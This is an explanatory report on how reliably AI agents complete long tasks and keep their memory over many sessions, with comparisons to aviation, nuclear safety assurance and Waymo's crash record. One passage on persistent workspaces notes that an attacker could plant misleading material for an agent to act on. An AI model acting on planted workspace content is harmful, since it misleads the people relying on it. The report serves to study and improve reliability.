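| Longest task with 90% success | 91 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Chance of completing a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard makes this agent less reliable on short tasks because more of the risk comes at the start. It improves reliability only on tasks longer than ten hours, and the agent still fails most of those.

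Ord warned against relying on either METR's curve or the Weibull curve for high success rates, and called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's curve fitted the data slightly better, but the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Hamilton and Ord inferred how the hazard changes during a task by comparing tasks of different lengths. This can mislead if some tasks are harder than others that take people the same time. For example, half the tasks of every length might be easy for an agent and half hard. The hazard would be constant within every task, with a half-life of 16 hours for easy tasks and one hour for hard ones.

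| Time a human needs | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 0.002% | 25% |

The hazard never falls in any task, although the last column alone suggests that the agent's chance of failing drops from 27% in the first hour to about 4% in each hour between the eighth and the sixteenth. The agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks by the eighth hour, so the later figures describe the easy ones.

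Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that it undermines the inference whenever an agent's results follow METR's curve with β at or below 1, because a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or one with rising hazards, can produce exactly the same curve. If tasks differ in difficulty but share the same Weibull shape, a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within each task is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53.

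In METR's own data, tasks of similar length differ a great deal in how often an agent succeeds at them. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, six independent attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time.

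### What two attempts at the same task reveal

Zhao gets around the problem by counting how often two attempts at the same task both succeed. In the table above, the agent completes 84% of easy four-hour tasks and 6% of hard ones. The chance that two independent attempts both succeed is 0.84² for an easy task and 0.06² for a hard one, which averages about 36%. This is also the agent's chance of completing an eight-hour task. The two chances are exactly equal because, under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a four-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an eight-hour task of the same difficulty. This holds for any number of kinds of task.

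If the hazard rate fell during each task, completing one long task would be as unlikely as completing two short ones only if the long task were more than twice the length of each short one. If the hazard rate rose, the long task could be less than twice as long. For a Weibull hazard with shape k, the long task would be 2^(1/k) times as long as each short one.

Zhao applied this test to METR's public records of individual runs. No model's factor was above 2 with 95% confidence, so the data give no evidence of a falling hazard, though they don't rule one out. On METR's older set of tasks, five models had horizons of at least 100 minutes. Their estimated factors were between about 1.2 and 1.35, all below 2 with 95% confidence, which suggests a rising hazard. For this result, Zhao compared only runs from different batches, because a technical problem could make runs launched together succeed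 or fail together. On the newer set, Zhao could make the same comparison for five such models, and three had factors clearly below 2. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed and compared all pairs of runs, none of the ten strong models had a factor clearly below 2.

The evidence for a rising hazard also depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. Attempts at the same task must be independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and METR must not have distorted that mix by repeating some tasks more than others. Interpreting the result as a change in hazard during a task also requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one.

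This last assumption seems especially doubtful. Suppose an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, perhaps because it lacks a necessary skill. Two attempts at the same task then both succeed as often as one does, so the factor is 1, as it would be if the hazard rose extremely steeply. Yet the agent may not become more error-prone as it works. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks partly fit this pattern. Zhao acknowledges that the difficulty of tasks may grow faster than the time people need for them, and says that settling the question requires observing the same task at several lengths. Zhao's paper is a recent single-author preprint, and Zhao checked the proofs but used AI assistants for much of the mathematics.

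### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment of roughly this kind, in which they could check every step. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed, and the task required no planning.

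Nearly every model except the smallest was almost perfect at the first step. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no errors after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers of their own and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so the length of the conversation itself reduces accuracy. This part of the decline almost disappeared in very large models. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, in larger models too. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way continues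 a series of mistakes with more mistakes.

Self-conditioning makes an agent that has just made a mistake less likely to get the next step right, so it can't explain the first mistake. The effect hardly matters if one error ruins the task, but it makes recovery harder in tasks where the agent could still recover.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier answers from the conversation helped other models, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. A related test measured how many steps of addition models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models that answered without reasoning managed no more than about six. Sinha and colleagues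 describe their findings as observations about the models of 2025, and the results might change with different training.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how changing the system around the model reduced the effect of errors. The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but failed almost completely as the number of disks grew.

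The system worked as follows:

1. It asked the model for a single move, and gave it only the general strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move.
2. It discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of confusion.
3. It asked the same question repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passed the winning move and the new positions to a fresh copy of the model.

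If p is the chance that a single answer is right, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the correct answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, its chance of completing the puzzle is about 1 in 10^456. If a move must lead by two votes to be chosen, the chance rises to 35%, and if it must lead by three, to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model, and their system made all the moves without an error.

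The result refutes the idea that a system built from error-prone language models must fail within a few hundred or a few thousand steps. The compounding formula still applies to the errors that survive voting, so with a fixed lead of three votes, this system would also fail eventually if it ran forever. But the lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. An operator could therefore keep the total hazard finite by gradually raising the lead, as long as the model's mistakes remained independent.

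The method's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. Voting helps only if the correct answer is the most likely one. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of an error from 60% to 77%, and requiring a lead of ten raises it to 98%. One such move among a million would have ruined the result. In a trial of 10,000 moves with two attempts at each, the model never got the same move wrong twice. The full run, though, had more repeated errors than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of repeated errors.

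### Work without an answer key

The puzzle has features that most long tasks lack. Each move has one correct answer under the given strategy, and a few lines of text describe everything the next copy of the model needs. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they could measure the error rate in advance because they knew the solution. They acknowledge that finding a good way to divide a task automatically is an open problem. A short conventional program could solve the puzzle perfectly, though their aim was to test language models.

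METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. If an agent passes on a summary to a fresh copy at each step, the summary may omit a detail that becomes important an hour later. If it passes on everything, it also passes on its mistakes. Voting is also harder, because different repairs can both work. A person or another model must decide which answers count as the same, and can get this wrong.

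The evidence from messier work is less encouraging than the evidence from the puzzle. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on tasks with features such as limited resources or a changing environment than on tidier tasks of the same length, although performance improved over time at a similar rate on both. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI to argue that horizons on real research work are much shorter than on METR's tasks. He also writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

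Voting among copies of a model has particular trouble catching a misunderstood request. If a doctor asks an agent to "stop the old prescription" and the patient has two, every copy may vote for the same wrong one. The agent could then carry out every later step correctly and still stop the wrong prescription.

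## Do AI agents deteriorate over many sessions of use?

An AI agent can get worse over months of use even if nobody changes its underlying model. Many agents keep notes from one session (a conversation or piece of work) to the next. These notes affect what the agent does later, so a wrong or missing note can cause a failure long after the session where the agent made the mistake. This resembles software aging, except that a restart does not erase the notes.

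An agent with a memory typically works as follows:

1. After a session, it writes down what seems important.
2. It adds this to its older notes, and may rewrite or delete some of them to save space.
3. When a new request arrives, it searches its notes or reads all of them.
4. It acts on what it finds.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, distinguish four ways in which such a memory can deteriorate. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to prepare prescriptions:

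- Compression: the agent shortens "allergic to penicillin" to "has allergies", and the important detail is gone.
- Interference: the agent has notes on hundreds of allergies, and its search returns another patient's.
- Revision: a doctor raises a dose from 5 to 10 milligrams, but the agent still uses 5.
- Maintenance: the clinic switches to a new model, which deletes notes that the old one had kept.

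### Fifty sessions with ten kinds of memory

To measure these effects, Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench, a test in which a program generates long series of conversations between a user and an assistant. The conversations cover six settings: research, daily life, project decisions, software, a personal notebook, and a mix of travel, shopping and email. In the first eight sessions, the user mentions facts such as a library membership number. Later, the user mentions other people's library numbers, and some of the user's own details keep changing. At up to ten points between session 8 and session 50, the researchers asked the assistant about these facts and used fixed rules to compare its answers with the correct ones.

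They tried ten memory systems with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and ran most combinations on 18 series of conversations. A strong model that could read the whole history answered 99% of the questions correctly, so the conversations did contain the answers. These are some of the results with GPT-6 Luna, one of the newer models in the test:

| Memory design | Facts missing from memory at session 50 | Drop in accuracy on facts still in memory | Changed details answered with the wrong version | Extra facts lost after a change of model |
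|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every exchange and search them | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
| Let the model edit a notebook | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
| Rewrite one summary after every session | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24% |
| Keep the latest session and summarise the rest | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1% |
| Extract facts and search them (SimpleMem) | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0% |

The four columns measure compression, interference, revision and maintenance. To measure maintenance, the researchers gave the memory to a different model at session 30 and compared the result with a parallel run that kept the original model.

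A design that did well on one measure often did badly on another. Keeping every exchange lost no information, but searches of those exchanges increasingly returned facts about the wrong person. The design in the fourth row nearly always kept the latest version of a changing detail. But it lost almost every fact that the user had mentioned only once, because its summary could be at most 2% as long as the history it replaced, or about 1,800 words for 50 sessions.

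Better models helped when they could read the full history. In that setup, GPT-4o mini, an older model, lost 85 percentage points of accuracy on the facts between sessions 8 and 50, ending at 8%. GPT-6 Luna lost 6 points, ending at 94%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 stayed at about 97%. With the design that searches stored exchanges, the three models ended closer together, at 58%, 62% and 69%, because even a better model cannot use a passage that the search doesn't find.

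Upgrading the model can also do damage. When Haiku 5.5 took over a memory of the fourth kind from Haiku 4.5, the memory lost an extra 64% of the facts it had held at session 8. An earlier version of the test had a harsher event, in which the operator erased the agent's history. According to AgingBench's *Reference & methodology*, the agent did not recover and finished with a score of 0.083, compared with 0.250 in a run without the erasure.

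### How two agents forgot a cosmetics brand

Zhu and colleagues traced one fact through two of these memories. In session 4, while writing a shopping list for skincare products, the user mentioned being loyal to a brand called VelvetEssence. The user never mentioned it again, but did talk about brands that other people liked.

The first agent, which used GPT-4o mini and a notebook, recorded VelvetEssence as the user's preferred "store". In session 9 the user said that a neighbour had become fond of MoonAura cosmetics, and the agent noted it. By session 12, the agent answered "MoonAura" when the researchers asked which cosmetics brand the user liked. The note about VelvetEssence was still there, but only the note about the neighbour contained the word "cosmetics". After session 24 the model deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five. From session 40 onwards the agent named LushLuxe,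 a college roommate's favourite.

The second agent used GPT-6 Luna and rewrote one summary after every session. It answered correctly up to session 30. As the summary grew, the line about VelvetEssence moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. The summary then exceeded its word limit, and the software cut the excess from the end, including that line. After that, the agent mostly replied that it did not know, but at session 45 it named the wrong brand.

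To find out which step was at fault in such cases, the researchers repeated questions while replacing parts of the process. First they gave the model every relevant stored note. If the answer was then correct, the search had failed. If it was still wrong, they gave the model the original passages from the conversations, and a correct answer meant that the notes had lost information. In one example, the user asked which bank's service worked with their budgeting app, and six of seven memory systems named the bank that worked with someone else's app. The search was at fault in three of the six and the notes in the other three, so the same wrong answer needed different fixes.

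GPT-6 Luna answered wrongly only 2 or 3% of the time at session 50 when given the original passages. When the researchers mixed those passages into what the agent normally saw, the error rate rose to as much as 20%, depending on the memory system. Bad notes can therefore mislead a model even when it also has the right information.

### Questions that need the whole history

Some questions, such as how many times a patient's dose has changed, can't be answered from any single passage. Zhu and colleagues tested questions like this on longer series of 200 sessions. Given the full history, GPT-6 Luna counted correctly 92% of the time when a detail had gone through six versions, but only 6% of the time when it had gone through thirty. It still identified the current version 83% of the time. A conventional program could keep an exact count by adding one at every change, and the researchers suggest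 storing such values in a structured form instead of having the model work them out from text.

Tests that use direct questions also overstate how well an agent's memory works in use. People usually ask an assistant to write to "my nutritionist" rather than ask who their nutritionist is, so it has to recognise that it needs the name. Accuracy was lower when the researchers phrased their questions as such tasks. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and the agent asked for the missing detail in only a minority of them, so a user may not notice that it has forgotten something.

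### Agents that keep working without a reset

AgingBench mostly tests answers, but an agent's actions can also change its environment. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, filling the machine and handling the money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well in its best run. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. It looked for a support team that did not exist, sent increasingly urgent emails and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation continued to charge fees, it sent an email about "Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination".

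In this run, the agent had a false belief about a delivery date, and everything it wrote afterwards built on that belief. A lack of memory does not obviously explain this, because a larger memory would have preserved the mistake too, whereas checking the delivery again might have corrected it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so this run is poor evidence about current agents. A later edition, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a similar test with vending machines at several sites.

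A reset clears false beliefs of this kind, but it also deletes useful knowledge. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) examined this trade-off in long data-analysis tasks. As the tasks went on, agents took on average 4.3 fewer steps per request, because they relied more on what they had already built and did less checking. Resetting the agent's working environment once during each task improved accuracy in tasks where the agent had been doing badly and reduced it where the agent had been doing well.

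Part of that pattern may be due to chance. The researchers grouped tasks by the agent's accuracy without a reset, then compared those same scores with its accuracy after a reset. Some tasks will have ended up in the worst group through bad luck, and the agent would probably have done better on them in a second attempt even if the reset had no effect. Likewise, it would have tended to do worse on the best group.

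Agents benefited from experience in other experiments. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), an agent used an email program through a browser to carry out chains of up to ten instructions, each starting from the state the previous one had left. Two methods of learning from earlier runs each increased the share of chains it completed, at every length. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared research agents that kept their workspace from one task to the next with agents that started afresh each time. Keeping the workspace helped when time or computing power was limited, and the advantage narrowed as those limits rose.

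These research agents also made mistakes because of what they had kept in their workspace. Some applied a lesson from an earlier task to a new one where it was false. The paper warns that over a longer series of tasks, one incorrect assumption or outdated instruction in the workspace could affect many later tasks, and that an attacker could plant misleading material there.

### Unreliable from the first day

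An agent can also fail often over years of use without deteriorating, because it repeats similar tasks many times and may not succeed every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks in ordinary software, with ten attempts at each task. The agents succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of the tasks, they succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

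Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether this problem is going away. They defined twelve measures in four groups: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with technical faults and rephrased requests, whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and how much harm its failures cause. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, rephrased it in five ways, and made some of the agent's tools fail.

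Overall reliability improved only slightly during those two years, although the models became much more accurate. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Recent models were better at estimating how often they were right and broke fewer rules. They handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when a request was rephrased. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

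It matters how the researchers defined consistency. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its score for consistent outcomes on that task is

(2p − 1)²

On this measure of reliability, an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. An agent that improves from never succeeding to succeeding 80% of the time looks less reliable. Rabanser and colleagues meant to separate reliability from accuracy, and the distinction is useful to someone who needs to predict what an agent will do. This score makes up only a ninth of their overall figure, so it can't explain much of the slow progress. Still, their result doesn't mean that agents fail as often as they did in 2024.

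None of this measures decline over time. Failures accumulate even at a constant rate, so a hospital would have to compare early and late failure rates to know whether its agent was deteriorating.

### Can better memory stop the decline?

Engineers could fix much of the decline that AgingBench measured, because they chose the 2% limit on summaries and the rule that cuts off the end of a long one. Text takes up so little disk space that a clinic could also keep the original record of every conversation. Results from the earlier version of the test also suggest that design matters. The project's website, *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, reports that changing only how carefully an agent condensed its notes altered its half-life by a factor of 4.5, more than any change of model did.

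Some difficulties arise in any design, however. An agent that condenses its notes has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will be asked, while one that keeps everything soon has too much to read. The test's 50-session histories contain about 122,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. At that rate, an agent with 20 sessions a day would accumulate about 89 million tokens in five years, far too many to read before every request. It would have to search them, and more entries mean more chances of retrieving the wrong one.

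An ordinary database avoids both problems for facts that somebody can anticipate. If it has separate fields for the patient, drug, dose and date, it can return one patient's current dose no matter how many other patients' records it contains. But a patient may mention something the database has no field for, such as trouble swallowing tablets, and then the agent again depends on its notes.

The best results suggest the decline can be small. When Haiku 5.5 kept its own notebook, it answered 92% of the fact questions correctly at session 50, 5 percentage points lower than at session 8. An 8% error rate would still be far too high for a list of drug allergies, and nobody knows what happens to such a notebook after thousands of sessions. The figures come from invented conversations, and the program put 200 sessions' worth of competing facts into 50. An agent in ordinary use might decline more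 slowly, or run into problems the program did not include.

The longest series in the test had 200 sessions. An agent with 20 sessions a day would reach that number in ten days and complete 36,500 sessions in five years. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), which describes exercises for training agents to use files as memory, has shopping tasks that last only six sessions. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year, but that year contains only the changes its designers thought to include.

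A clinic that uses such an agent for longer than anyone has tested it would have to check for decline itself. Forgotten details seldom show in the agent's ordinary replies, so staff could regularly ask it about facts they have already checked, and phrase some of the questions as tasks. If the clinic also kept the original conversations, it could rebuild the agent's notes from them when the answers began to worsen.

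## How do safety-critical fields rely on systems that can fail?

A clinic that checks its agent's memory and keeps the original records is prepared for the agent to fail. Aviation and nuclear power take a similar approach. Regulators limit how often each kind of failure may happen, and engineers add backups, monitor the equipment in service and fix problems. Driverless taxis now have a long enough record to show how well this approach works for AI.

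### How aviation sets and meets its limits

Aviation regulators set stricter limits for failures that could do more harm. A failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely should happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. The limit for the next most serious kind of failure is about once in ten million flight hours.

The strictest limit comes from a rough calculation in the regulators' guidance. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and their technical systems caused about a tenth of these. Passengers already accepted that level of risk, and regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours from all the systems together. They then guessed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion flight hours.

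Some railway signalling apparently has a limit of one failure in a trillion hours, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues. Nobody can test software for long enough to confirm such figures, so aviation authorities approve software by examining how it was developed. The usual standard, DO-178C, lists objectives for developers, such as checking that the code follows from the requirements. Rushby and colleagues count 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 69, 62 and 26 for the next three levels down. The highest level also requires independent people to check more of the work. But its failure limit is 100 times stricter than the next level's, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that two more objectives and some extra checks make software 100 times as reliable.

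Assessors do not expect to find faults in software of this kind. Rushby and colleagues write that finding any would cast serious doubt on the development process. In their account, evidence about that process supports a probability that the software has no dangerous faults.

Doubt about such evidence can matter more than the failure rate itself. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is confident that a system rarely fails but cannot describe what happens if that belief is wrong. If the expert is 99% sure that the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, the worst case is that it fails every time in the remaining 1%. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as

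0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 = 0.01001

or about one in 100, a thousand times the rate that the expert believed in. To support a figure of one in 1,000, the expert's doubt would have to be less than one in 1,000. This worst case is extreme, because a few tests would expose a system that always fails. A long record without failure makes the result much less severe.

Airlines build up such a record gradually. Suppose assessors give a program a 90% chance of being fault-free, and it completes 1,000 test flights without failure. Its chance of completing another 1,000 is then at least 97%, whatever failure rate a faulty version would have. For the next million flights, that minimum falls to about 90%. But a new type of aircraft makes few flights in its first six months, and if those go well, the longer record supports a larger fleet for the next six. Rushby and colleagues describe this as a way to "bootstrap"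 confidence. Starting with a small fleet gives engineers a chance to find a fault while few aircraft depend on the program, though it doesn't make the program less likely to have had a fault from the start.

### Backups that fail together

Engineers also install backups. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers and needs two, and each fails once in 10,000 hours on average. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects all three, such as a shared design fault, they fail together about once in a million hours. The shared cause accounts for nearly all the risk, and adding a fourth computer of the same type would hardly reduce that risk. The four generator controllers on the Boeing 787 had this weakness because their counters were identical.

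In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs would avoid shared faults. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified missile-defence task, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently.

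Programs can fail together even when their programmers make different mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Take two programs that each fail on 10% of hard inputs, independently, and never on easy ones. If 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million given by multiplying their overall failure rates. The second program is still a useful backup, since it works in nine out of ten cases where the first fails. Two AI models trained on similar data may also tend to fail on the same images.

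### A simple backup for a complex system

The designers of the Sizewell B nuclear power station paired a computerised shutdown system with a simpler one made of conventional hardware. The original requirement was for the software to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it was called on, but Bishop and colleagues report that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant showed that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for the hardware system. Regulators licensed the reactor on that basis, before the simulated emergencies that supported the figure had taken place.

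Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 how much a simple backup can add. Let A be a complex system and B a simple one, either of which can prevent an accident. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An accident requires both A and B to fail on the same demand.
2. If B has no relevant fault, it never fails. So both can fail only if A fails and B has a fault.
3. Whether B has a fault is a fact about how engineers built it, and does not change from one demand to the next. B is therefore no more likely to have a fault when the demand happens to be hard for A.

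This makes it legitimate to multiply two probabilities:

chance that both fail ≤ chance that A fails × chance that B has a fault

If system A fails on one demand in 1,000 and system B has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail on the same demand is at most one in 100,000. This calculation requires separate reasons for trusting each system. If there is also one chance in 10,000 that both teams worked from the same wrong requirement, which would make both systems fail every time, the limit rises to about 1.1 in 10,000, and the possible shared mistake contributes ten times as much risk as everything else.

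Robin Bloomfield and Rushby extended this approach to AI in 2024, in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They think it is infeasible to understand a learned component as thoroughly as a critical role requires. They therefore propose trusting it as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can check by conventional methods. The short program that limits the drug pump's dose is such a guard.

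Cars are harder to guard. A simple program can brake when an obstacle is too close, but recognising the obstacle usually requires another learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using diverse methods and restricting each model to narrow conditions. This reduces the risk that both models miss the same pedestrian, but engineers still can't treat the second model as possibly fault-free. A guard can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't.

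### Decades of cautious change

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that manufacturers made airliners reliable by flying similar designs for decades, investigating accidents thoroughly and changing the designs slowly. Because each new aircraft resembled the last, the lessons of earlier accidents still applied. He doesn't credit calculations and tests, which he says could not have established that catastrophic failures are as rare as they are.

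Concorde, an unusual design that few airlines flew, had its first fatal crash in 2000 after fewer than 100,000 flights, a far worse record than that of ordinary airliners. Changing a familiar design can also be dangerous. Boeing added a function to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. False readings contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

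AI developers can gather experience faster than Boeing could, since one company may run thousands of copies and update them all within hours. But they also change their systems much faster. If a company replaces its model every six months, a ten-year record of good service covers twenty models. The company could update less often, as aircraft manufacturers do, but in a changing hospital or city the model would then drift further out of date.

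Downer's argument is therefore discouraging for AI in jobs where every early failure is a disaster. It is more hopeful where most early failures are minor and developers can learn from them, as they have tried to do with cars.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs about 4,000 driverless taxis in American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

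| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opened | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

This amounts to about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes for Waymo, compared with 58 for human drivers. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference, although the count is small. Even if Waymo's true average over this distance were nine serious crashes, it would have had three or fewer only about 2% of the time.

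Waymo's own researchers made this comparison, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. The crash reports and mileage are public, so others can check the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body for American car insurers, did its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small. The institute still had to rely on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. It could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not provide theirs.

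Crash rates for human drivers and driverless cars are easy to compare wrongly. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100. A driverless car that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, but it looks twice as bad when compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting the vehicles in crashes, for both human drivers and its own cars. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

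Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive to show that it matches the human death rate, but that figure applies only if nobody dies.

### Faults that appeared in service

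Waymo's cars have also failed repeatedly in new or rare situations. By late 2025 the Austin school district had recorded them illegally passing stopped school buses 19 times, once while a pupil was crossing the street. Waymo changed the software in November and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. A year later the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

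In April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of road and did not stop. Fox Business reports in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) that the software could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down without stopping. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect.

Waymo has found it harder to fix how its cars handle road works on freeways. It stopped using freeways in May 2026, filed a recall in June after its cars entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, and resumed freeway service later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into the same closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that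 were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed another recall for closed lanes, although it had not finished a remedy, and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which something blocked a car's view of the officer it was obeying, The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Waymo said the incidents in closed lanes had caused no collisions or injuries.

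All of this is consistent with the low injury rates. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so injury counts leave it out, but each such incident carries some risk of killing a child. Koopman has argued that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo's comparison also covers only ordinary streets, so it is not evidence that the cars are safe on freeways, where California found the hazard.

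Bishop's calculation for a fleet showed that total failures depend on how often repairs succeed. The first corrections for school buses and road works did not fully fix the problems. Still, the Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars. Engineers can evidently make a fleet safer overall even when some faults remain after several attempts to remove them.

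### Which drivers should Waymo be compared with?

The right comparison depends on what the driverless car replaces. Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver, which includes drunk or tired drivers and people with old cars. Critics cited by Infobae say that comparing these drivers with new cars full of sensors mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, which human-driven cars can also have.

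A sober driver in a new car would need an injury-crash rate 82% below the average to match Waymo's figures. Waymo says crash records identify some of these drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so their crash rate is difficult to calculate. Waymo has worked with the insurer Swiss Re to compare its cars with the newest human-driven cars.

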